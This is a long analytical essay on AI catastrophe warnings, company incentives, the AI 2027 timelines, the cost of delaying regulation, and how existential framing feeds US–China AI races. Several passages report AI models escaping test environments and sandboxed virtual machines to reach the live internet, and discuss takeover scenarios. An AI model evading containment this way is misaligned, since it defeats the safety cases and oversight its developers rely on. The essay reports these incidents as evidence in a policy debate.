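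Amodei's public statements on legislation only partly fit the capture explanation. A large company that wanted protection would probably ask for one federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei asked for nearly the opposite in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay he published on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should mostly be free to go further. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that obeying the new law should not protect companies from liability. He also proposes testing and auditing for frontier models, which few small companies can afford to build, so the heaviest burden would fall on Anthropic and its closest competitors.

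The same essay supports three bills aimed at restraining Chinese AI. This position fits the capture explanation best because the bills would hinder competitors that offer cheaper models, but many people with no stake in Anthropic also support such restrictions.

The critics also disagree about which way the warnings push the law. According to the capture explanation, companies warn of catastrophe because they want regulation. O'Sullivan thinks companies get "minimal regulation" by taking the role of humanity's guardian. Either could be true of a particular company, but if a critic counts both strict and lax rules as proof of self-interest, neither outcome could disprove the claim.

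### Why a benefit does not prove a motive

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two groups of supporters. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted to sell illegal alcohol while the shops were closed. The bootleggers' profits did not make the Baptists insincere, or show whether the law was a good one. In 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, applied the idea to AI and called some AI executives bootleggers.

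A person can sincerely warn of catastrophe and also benefit from the warning. A dentist earns money by finding a cavity, but the cavity may still be there. Amodei is open about one way a reputation for caution helps Anthropic. When recruits choose the company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to become more interested in the practice. He wants rivals to copy it, and Anthropic gets the recruits in the meantime.

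Companies that reject the warnings have financial interests too. Meta would face fewer restrictions if legislators thought the danger was imaginary, and so would many of the start-ups that Andreessen's firm backs. A financial interest in a claim isn't enough to refute it, because by that reasoning Anthropic's interest would show that AI is safe and Meta's would show that it is dangerous.

People with much less to gain have given the same warnings. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers, and Yoshua Bengio is an academic. They may still gain attention, and researchers can now get large grants for work on catastrophic risk, but neither benefit depends on Anthropic's share price.

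The warnings are also older than the companies. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* a year before OpenAI existed. This is a problem for Philip Ball's article in Prospect magazine, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, whose headline calls the threat "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Ball himself mentions Bostrom's book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, neither of which came from an AI company. His more careful claim is that the industry has exploited old stories about intelligent machines to set the terms of the debate. He also thinks that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves", in which case they are mistaken but not lying.

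### What Anthropic gave up

A company's sacrifices are better evidence than its words that it believes its own warnings, provided that a company that didn't believe them would be less likely to make those sacrifices. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Ortutay reports that he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. About six weeks later, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

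On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly so the company could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers needed to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

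The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive because of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of two to three days and adds that the group's model probably underestimates this slightly. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

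Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long the wait would delay superintelligence, so their estimates are not independent of the project's own.

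| Measure | Source | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

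A 14-day wait can add up to a longer delay than a six-week one because it repeats for each new model. All these figures are much smaller than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in September. They also depend on the waits lasting throughout the period of rapid progress, and Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

The estimate of two to three days measures the benefit to the world from slower progress, not the loss to Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, it would give up nearly half its lead in pretraining. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from better security and alignment, which were the reasons for the delay.

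The timing also gives reason to doubt that Anthropic chose the delay to attract investors. Amodei announced it less than two weeks after the shares began trading, too late to win over buyers at the debut. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic had told investors that it would not slow down alone, so the delay went a little further than the company had suggested.

Anthropic has made other sacrifices. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that it was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Nolan describes a larger risk to the business. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The company warned investors that the dispute could drive away other customers. The refusal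 is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue on principle, but surveillance and autonomous weapons are different dangers from extinction.

### OpenAI's pauses

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in August 2026, after one of its models escaped from a test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also gave as a reason preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety rules.

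A broader pause followed the next month. On 20 September, an AI agent that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. Because the assumption about internet access was false, OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

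This pause is weaker evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's delay, because any careful company would stop work after finding a gap in its defences, whatever it thought about extinction. The shortage of computing power may also have made the pause less of a sacrifice, if OpenAI could use the idle chips to serve customers. But OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

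The incident is better evidence that AI is dangerous than that companies warn about it for their own gain. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI later set its strongest models to attack the improved defences. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. A company might exaggerate such results, but admitting that its security had failed is unlikely to attract business customers.

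### Choosing the warnings and the remedies

The claim that AI companies invented the warnings for commercial gain is therefore hard to defend. Their commercial interests may still affect which warnings people hear and which remedies they consider.

Money and access help some warnings to spread. Amodei can publish an essay that journalists cover within hours, fund a super PAC and meet the president, as he and other AI executives did on 29 September. Academics who have said similar things for years can rarely do any of this. Ball complains that journalists assume the people who make AI know best and rarely ask where the claims come from. But companies do not control which warnings become famous. Coxon's did, although he was a 27-year-old junior researcher with no marketing department.

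The evidence that AI companies gain by warning of catastrophe is strongest in the remedies they propose. Amodei and the AI Futures Project agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they propose different remedies. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and proposes audits, evaluators inside companies and waiting periods, all of which would let Anthropic stay in business. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and the company told investors that without this it would lose to its rivals. Amodei's proposed speed limit would slow this work but still allow much of it.

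None of this requires anyone to be dishonest. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, while the AI Futures Project thinks it would take many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely. Someone who held the second view would be unlikely to found an AI company or stay at one for long. The people who run these companies will therefore tend to think the danger is serious but manageable, and their proposals will reflect that. A legislator could reasonably accept Amodei's reasons for a 60-day waiting period and still ask someone without shares in Anthropic whether 60 days is long enough.

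## What do short deadlines do to decisions?

Whether a 60-day wait is long enough depends partly on how soon dangerous AI might arrive, and forecasts of that can change within months. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of their group, which is called the AI Futures Project, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They concluded that pausing or slowing frontier development was "incredibly urgent". They published quickly for that reason, and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions. Nine days later, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, presented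 similar dates to readers of Defense One, an American military news site.

A date gives people a reason to act only if they also believe that acting before it would reduce the danger and that acting afterwards would be too late or much harder.

### The "AI 2027" scenario

The best-known short timeline is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material as a story. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and China steals one of its models. The story has two endings (summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). In one, a negotiated slowdown leads to a carefully managed future. In the other, the race continues and a misaligned superintelligence ends all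 human life.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the mental work of AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task, much better than the best person | December 2027 |

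The first date comes mainly from a trend in the length of the longest coding tasks that AI can handle. The evaluation group METR measures that length by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. It doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. The team calculated that if the trend kept accelerating, by March 2027 AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person years. They then allowed for the difference between METR's tasks and real work.

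Such a forecast is very sensitive to the doubling time. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes 11 doublings (2¹¹ = 2,048). That would take 44 months if the doubling time is four months and 77 months if it is seven, a difference of almost three years.

For the later dates, the team estimated how long each step would take if only people worked on the software, then adjusted for how much AI would speed up the work. If a step would take people five years and AI made the work ten times faster, it would take six months. The team thought the progress it described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so that progress might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

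The team considered 2027 only the most likely single year, but many readers took it for a confident prediction. A year can be the most likely one and still have only a 20% chance of being right. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the date by which he gave it an even chance of arriving, was 2028, and Eli Lifland's was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that things would probably go more slowly. Forecasters from FutureSearch's *AI 2027* project, who contributed to the research, also put less weight on early dates than the team did. On the podcast AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland defended the detail, saying that vague stories are more likely to be true but that a specific one gives people hypotheses to examine even if it is unlikely.

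### Readers in government

A short timeline can be a reason to hurry as well as a reason to stop. The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the New York Times in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Six days later, in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), the vice president told Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. When they discussed slowing down, Vance worried that China might not pause if the United States did.

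At a congressional hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a rogue AI army (U.S. Congress, 2025). He said this "nightmare scenario" should be "a wake-up call for Congress", though his main concern was China.

Both cases show that senior politicians had come across stories of runaway AI, but not that a date changed any official's decision.

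### A forecast that slipped and came back

The AI Futures Project publishes the changes in its forecasts, including old ones. The table below shows the date by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AGI had an even chance of existing, with AGI defined as an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

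| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

By November 2026 members of the group put the chance of such an AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

The biggest reason for the November change was a METR report. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. In August even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. But METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the low end would be much less dramatic.

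Until then, AI progress had mostly been slower than the scenario predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on a popular programming test by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%, as of July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

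These forecasters graded their own predictions, and the overall score depends on how they combine the grades. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have raised February's score from 65% to 75%. Newsroom America reports that Johannes Haus, an outside consultant, breaks the scenario into 66 testable claims and until recently put real progress at about 70% of the projected pace. His *AI 2027 Tracker* is not fully independent, though, because he checks his ratings against the AI Futures Project's own grades where he can.

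According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review found the scenario broadly right about revenue, data centre spending, electricity use, coding and hacking, but weaker on how these would affect society. The scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, and the team conceded in its August update that this had not happened. The team's largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI. A minister planning for 2027 needs to anticipate both trends in computing and how governments and voters will respond to them, and the responses are harder to predict.

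### What it costs to wait

A government can decide whether to hurry without knowing exactly when the danger will arrive. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion if the government made it now, but only $4 billion in two years, when better evidence would allow a better design. Suppose also that AI might cause $100 billion of harm during those two years, which making the rule now would prevent. If p is the chance of that harm, waiting costs 100p + 4 billion dollars on average, while acting now costs $10 billion. Acting now is therefore better if p is above 6%.

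Only the chance of harm within those two years matters to the decision to wait. Suppose one official thinks the harm is 50% likely to happen eventually but only 2% likely in the next two years. By her estimate, the expected loss from waiting is 6 (100 × 0.02 + 4), so the government should wait. A colleague thinks the harm is only 10% likely ever to happen but 8% likely in the next two years. By his estimate, the expected loss from waiting is 12, so the government should act now, even though he is much less worried overall.

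P(doom) normally has no date, so it is a poor guide to timing. A median date for AGI is not much better, because two experts who both say 2050 may differ tenfold on the probability that it arrives in the next two years.

If the harm is 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.06% (6 ÷ 10,000). It is lower still if the harm is the end of humanity. Nobody can distinguish a two-year risk of 0.06% from one of 0.01%, so almost any deadline that a credible person proposes will seem to justify acting at once.

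The calculation assumes that the rule works. If the rule has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing the harm of 10,000, the threshold goes back up to 6%. The calculation also assumes that acting early cannot cause a catastrophe. A hasty ban might drive research into secret laboratories with weaker safeguards. If the ban raised the chance of disaster there by as much as it lowered the chance elsewhere, it would not reduce the overall risk, however high the stakes.

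### What haste can cost

In the example, hurrying a rule adds 6 to its cost. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, thinks governments would get nothing in return. The article's subtitle is "Rushed regulation is bad regulation". Lind objects to regulating AI as a single technology because it has separate uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and national security. He thinks existing laws, modified where necessary, can deal with the threats. He notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, the competition regulator under President Biden, took surprisingly similar positions in September 2026.

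Existing law has an advantage in an emergency because it is already in force. But Lind overstates how much Khan agrees with him. In the post he quotes, she wants governments to pursue new efforts "alongside enforcing existing laws". Courts also mostly act after someone has been hurt, so they are little use against a harm that would kill everyone.

Covid supports Lind's argument less than his headline suggests. When infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by about five (2^(7/3) ≈ 5), so early action was valuable in March 2020 even though the evidence was poor. The better lesson from Covid is about when to lift restrictions. Some American school districts stayed closed long after restaurants had reopened, by which time officials knew far more about the risk to children.

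A deadline can also change who decides. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who then worked on existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, criticised their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They agreed that studying global catastrophes was vital, but argued that the field's most influential approach, which they called "techno-utopian", rested on moral views that most people do not share. They warned that this approach could lend support to dangerous emergency measures, and they wanted a wider public to help shape the field's policy recommendations. Any decision about whether to act now or wait should take their warning into account, because a government with extraordinary powers can also cause a catastrophe.

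A 2021 UnHerd essay about the pandemic explains why experts cannot settle such a question alone. Science can quantify risks and set out the trade-offs, but somebody still has to choose. A forecaster may be able to estimate p in the calculation, but everyone affected should help decide whether losing some privacy or delaying a medicine counts as a harm of 10 or 50.

*AI 2027* depicts a good deal of emergency politics. In the story, the White House wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and plans to seize its competitors' data centres. The government requires security clearances, and some employees sympathetic to AI safety are sidelined or fired because they might become whistleblowers. For months, only a small circle knows what the most advanced model can do. The team says it aimed for accuracy and was not recommending any of this. But if the story is realistic, a very short timeline leaves most citizens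 and legislators out of the decision.

Emergency powers may then outlast the emergency. Crawford (2022) describes the "state of exception", in which lawmaking typically moves from parliament to the executive until the danger passes. He notes that the philosopher Giorgio Agamben thinks this has almost become the rule in Western democracies. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* makes the same charge about AI oversight, claiming that extraordinary powers are "rarely surrendered willingly".

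The Patriot Act is a better example for the institute than the Covid restrictions it campaigned against, since democracies eventually ended their lockdowns. The US Congress passed the act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001 and gave 16 of its surveillance provisions an expiry date. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

### When the date slips

Missed dates can also damage forecasters' credibility. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo's team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". The AI Futures Project complained that such reports compared its most likely year with a different statistic, taken from a model that used Lifland's assumptions instead of Kokotajlo's. The complaint was fair, but Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was now more than two years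 later than before. The team had also put a year in the title of its forecast, so it was predictable that newspapers would treat that year as a deadline.

A legislator may reasonably hesitate to plan around dates that move as much as those in Kokotajlo's forecast. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law, and the forecast moved back by years and then forward again in about half that time. But anyone who stopped following the forecast in January would have missed the evidence that brought the dates forward in November.

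Cautious forecasters have been wrong too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result favors his earlier view, but he also rates his own forecasts as too slow.

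More deadlines are about to arrive. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected the company's prediction to be clearly falsified by the middle of that year. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* also predicts "AGI 2027", but Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that it gives no definition, so nobody will know how to score it. The report does score its old predictions, and it counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Publishing misses, as this report and the AI Futures Project do, protects credibility better than vagueness does, but few people whose predictions failed have done it.

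### Why waiting can be worse

Defenders of urgency reply that legislation is slow, so governments must start before the evidence is complete. This is right, but a law that takes two years to pass gives no protection during those years. If the government starts today, protection begins in year three; if it waits two years to start, protection begins in year five. The benefit of starting now is protection in years three and four, so the government should estimate the risk in those years.

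For someone who expects the decisive events in 2027, an ordinary law proposed in December 2026 will probably come too late. Only faster tools could help, such as executive orders, emergency legislation or the pauses that companies have already tried. These tools also involve the least public debate, so a shorter timeline strengthens both the case for urgency and the objections to it.

Late action may also be impossible. Once a company has published a model's weights, no regulator can recall every copy. Lifland and colleagues fear something similar if a company lets a misaligned AI do research to improve its successors, because people might then be unable to correct them. The likelihood of this is disputed, but claims that time is running out should give a specific reason like this one for why the effects of waiting could be irreversible.

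Some urgent measures, by contrast, are easy to undo. Suppose the government in the example could impose a two-year rule at a cost of 3, then replace it with the well-designed rule at a cost of 4. Acting now would cost 7 instead of 10, and the threshold would fall from 6% to 3%. A waiting period before companies use a new model for research could work like this. A surveillance system would be harder to reverse because the agencies that run it would have reasons to keep it. An expiry date helps, but a later legislature can remove the date, as happened with the Patriot Act.

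### AI as a normal technology

In the same month as *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which rejects the idea of a decisive deadline. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They treat inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and widespread adoption as separate stages. Adoption is slow because people have to change how they work. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with time to correct mistakes.

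They also distrust calculations like the one above, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. This objection is very strong when the threshold is 0.06%, but weaker at 6%, where a government only needs to judge whether the risk is clearly above or below the threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. If AI helps criminals find flaws in software, for instance, governments can help defenders use AI to find and fix them first. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. Nonproliferation is hard to enforce, and it concentrates power and creates single points of failure. If one of the few permitted companies is careless, there may be little else to protect people.

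Events since then have supported both sides in part. MIT Technology Review found that the scenario did better on capabilities than on social effects, as one would expect if adoption is slow. But an AI company can adopt its own tools almost immediately, without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. If METR is right about Anthropic, the part of the economy that matters most to *AI 2027* is moving much faster than the rest. The two sides disagree mainly about whether rapid progress inside a few companies could become dangerous before slower institutions can respond. If it could, resilience is a weak answer, because a society cannot recover from extinction.

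Narayanan and Kapoor later moved some way towards that concern. In November 2025 they joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in publishing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The two sides still disagreed about timelines, but they agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and that governments should watch for one.

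### Measures that do not need a date

The joint statement supported transparency, auditing and greater government capacity to follow AI development. These measures are useful whether timelines are short or long.

| Measure | If AI automates its own research in 2027 | If that takes decades |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits and reports of serious incidents | Officials learn early that a model is dangerous | Regulators learn which products fail and how |
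| Better defences for hospitals and power grids | An escaped or stolen model does less damage | Criminals with ordinary AI tools do less damage |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can reveal a secret breakthrough | Staff can report fraud or negligence |
| Technical experts in government | Somebody can check a company's claims in a crisis | Ministries write better rules for each use of AI |

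Most of these would cost about as much in two years as they do now. If a rule costs 4 either way, the threshold in the waiting calculation falls to zero, and any risk during the two years is a reason to start now. A government can adopt such measures without deciding whose forecast to believe.

A long, compulsory pause across the whole industry fails this test. It could be justified if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, but it would delay useful medicines and software for little benefit if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Leaving everything to the courts also fails the test, because it would not work if Lifland and colleagues are right.

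For expensive measures like a pause, a government could pass a law in advance that takes effect when auditors measure a specific change, for example that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research. Legislators would then have time to debate the law, and nobody would have to predict when that will happen. But the trigger is hard to measure accurately enough. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, so the company could argue that it was well below the threshold while its critics argued that it had crossed it months ago.

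## Does the language of survival feed an AI race between states?

A government that considers slowing AI down also has to consider what its rivals will do. In 2025, Vice President Vance worried that China might not pause if the United States did. Critics of existential framing think warnings about human extinction make this problem worse. Someone who hears that a technology is powerful enough to end humanity may conclude that their own country must have it first, and the warnings would then speed up the AI development they were meant to slow.

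That conclusion shifts the concern from everyone's survival, the subject of the 2023 extinction statement, to one country's position against another's.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitisation means turning an issue into a security threat that justifies extraordinary measures. The Copenhagen School, a group of scholars that included Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, developed the theory in the 1990s. In their account, a speaker with some authority declares that something threatens the existence of a "referent object", which is a thing people value, such as a nation or a way of life. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker can justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as emergency powers or secret budgets. The audience may be the public, a parliament or a few officials.

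Léonard and Kaunert, who study the role of the audience, explain that a speech is only a "securitising move", which fails if the audience rejects it. Rita Floyd requires action rather than the audience's approval. In her view, securitisation succeeds only when the speaker, or someone the speaker instructs, behaves differently and justifies the change by the threat the speaker named. By this test, a president who calls AI a mortal danger and then does nothing has not securitised it, however many people agree.

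The extinction statement was a securitising move with limited results. António Guterres and other leaders repeated it, so part of the audience accepted it, but no government halted the training of large models in response. The American order of June 2026 that closed two Anthropic models to all foreign nationals looks more like an extraordinary measure. However, its referent object was not humanity as a whole, since officials who thought the models endangered everyone would have had little reason to let Americans keep using them.

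Securitisation theory does not address whether a threat is real, so calling an issue securitised does not mean that anyone exaggerated it. Many scholars who use the theory still dislike securitisation, because it moves decisions to a small group and makes them harder to debate.

### The same words in three systems

If alarm about AI always led to the same policy, we would expect the largest powers to have built similar institutions. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts published by the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. All three governments write about safety and risk, and Guo and Zhang wanted to know what each one connects with those words.

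They moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which terms fell inside it together. They then drew a network for each jurisdiction, linking terms that often appeared close to each other, and calculated three measures. Degree centrality is the share of other terms to which a term is linked. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with terms that are themselves well connected, and Guo and Zhang use it to find the machinery of enforcement. Normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, measures how much more often two terms appear together than they would by chance:

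NPMI = ln[p(x,y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows containing term x, and p(x,y) is the share containing both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means they only appear together.

| | Highest degree centrality | Highest eigenvector centrality | Closest to "safety" by NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | High risk | Conformity assessment, notified body, quality management | Health, security |
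| United States | Risk | Education, employment, finance | Robustness, reliability |
| China | *Anquan* (both safety and security) | Generated content, labelling | Stability, evaluation |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. The EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate before sale. The United States treats it as a system that engineers can make more reliable and that each sector's regulator can supervise. China treats it as infrastructure that the state must keep stable, mainly by controlling what it produces. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability". Officials can sign the same declaration on AI safety and still run domestic procedures that have little in common.

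The American result is much weaker than the European one. A word that occurs once in a text falls inside 15 successive windows. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each fall inside exactly 15 windows, so each seems to occur only once. "Safety" also appears in 14 of the "robustness" windows and 12 of the "reliability" windows. By comparison, "health", the closest match in the EU texts, falls inside 975 windows. The published scores imply that the American network has only about 2,000 windows, compared with about 7,400 for the EU and 6,200 for China. By chance, "robustness" and "safety" would share about two windows (280 × 15 ÷ 2,012 ≈ 2.1), so a single passage could have produced the high score.

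Guo and Zhang also assume that fear of catastrophe helped to put AI on the agenda, and study only what happened afterwards. None of the leading terms in the three networks refers to extinction or to a rival state. The study therefore can't show whether existential language feeds a race, but it is evidence against the idea that alarm leads to the same policy everywhere. Guo and Zhang go too far when they argue that the lack of a shared object undermines explanations based on rivalry, because two governments can define safety differently and still want the same chips.

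### From "this could end humanity" to "we must have it first"

A person who believes that AI could end humanity will conclude that their country should build it first only if they also believe that somebody will build it whatever their own government does, that a rival would handle it worse or use it against them, and that its owner could control it. The last belief is hard to reconcile with the warning, since most people who fear extinction from AI fear that nobody will be able to control it. The race argument draws on the warning only for the idea of almost unlimited power.

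*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how common the race argument has become in the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The *AI 2027* scenario dramatises the same reasoning. In a passage that Lindsay quotes, the leaders of the scenario's AI company think they must keep going "or they will catastrophically lose to China", while others ask whether some AIs might go rogue.

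Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more careful case for racing in 2024. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for safety, for instance by pausing to work on alignment at the critical moment, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A country only just ahead could not risk doing either. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and would then accept American terms or be weak enough for the United States to overthrow with acceptable losses. He also assumes that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

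Some officials might race even if they took the danger seriously. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". If officials think losing to an adversary is intolerable, they may accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid that defeat.

### How much depends on the rival

An example with invented figures shows how the same fear can justify either racing or waiting. Suppose a government thinks that an AI system it builds now would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that a rival would have a 30% chance of finishing first. If the government delays to make its system safer, the system's risk falls to 6%, but the rival's chance of finishing first rises to 50%. Let r be the risk of catastrophe from the rival's system, and assume that only the first system matters.

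If the government goes now, the total risk is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3r, or 0.07 + 0.3r. If it delays, the total is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5r, or 0.03 + 0.5r. The two are equal when r is 20%.

| Risk from the rival's system (r) | Total risk if the government goes now | Total risk if it delays | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% | 5.5% | Delay |
| 10% | 10% | 8% | Delay |
| 20% | 13% | 13% | Neither |
| 30% | 16% | 18% | Go now |
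| 50% | 22% | 28% | Go now |

Two advisers could agree on every figure about their own country's AI and still give opposite advice because they disagree about the rival. In this example, fear of catastrophe supports racing only if the rival is more than twice as reckless as the government would be if it went ahead now. If the rival is equally careful, the government should wait.

Officials may also think that a rival's victory would be bad even if its AI were perfectly safe. Suppose they do, and r is only 10%. They will prefer to race if they consider such a victory more than one-ninth as bad as the catastrophe (0.10 + 0.90 × 1/9 = 0.20). Concern for the nation can therefore lead a government to race when it would wait if it considered only the risk to humanity.

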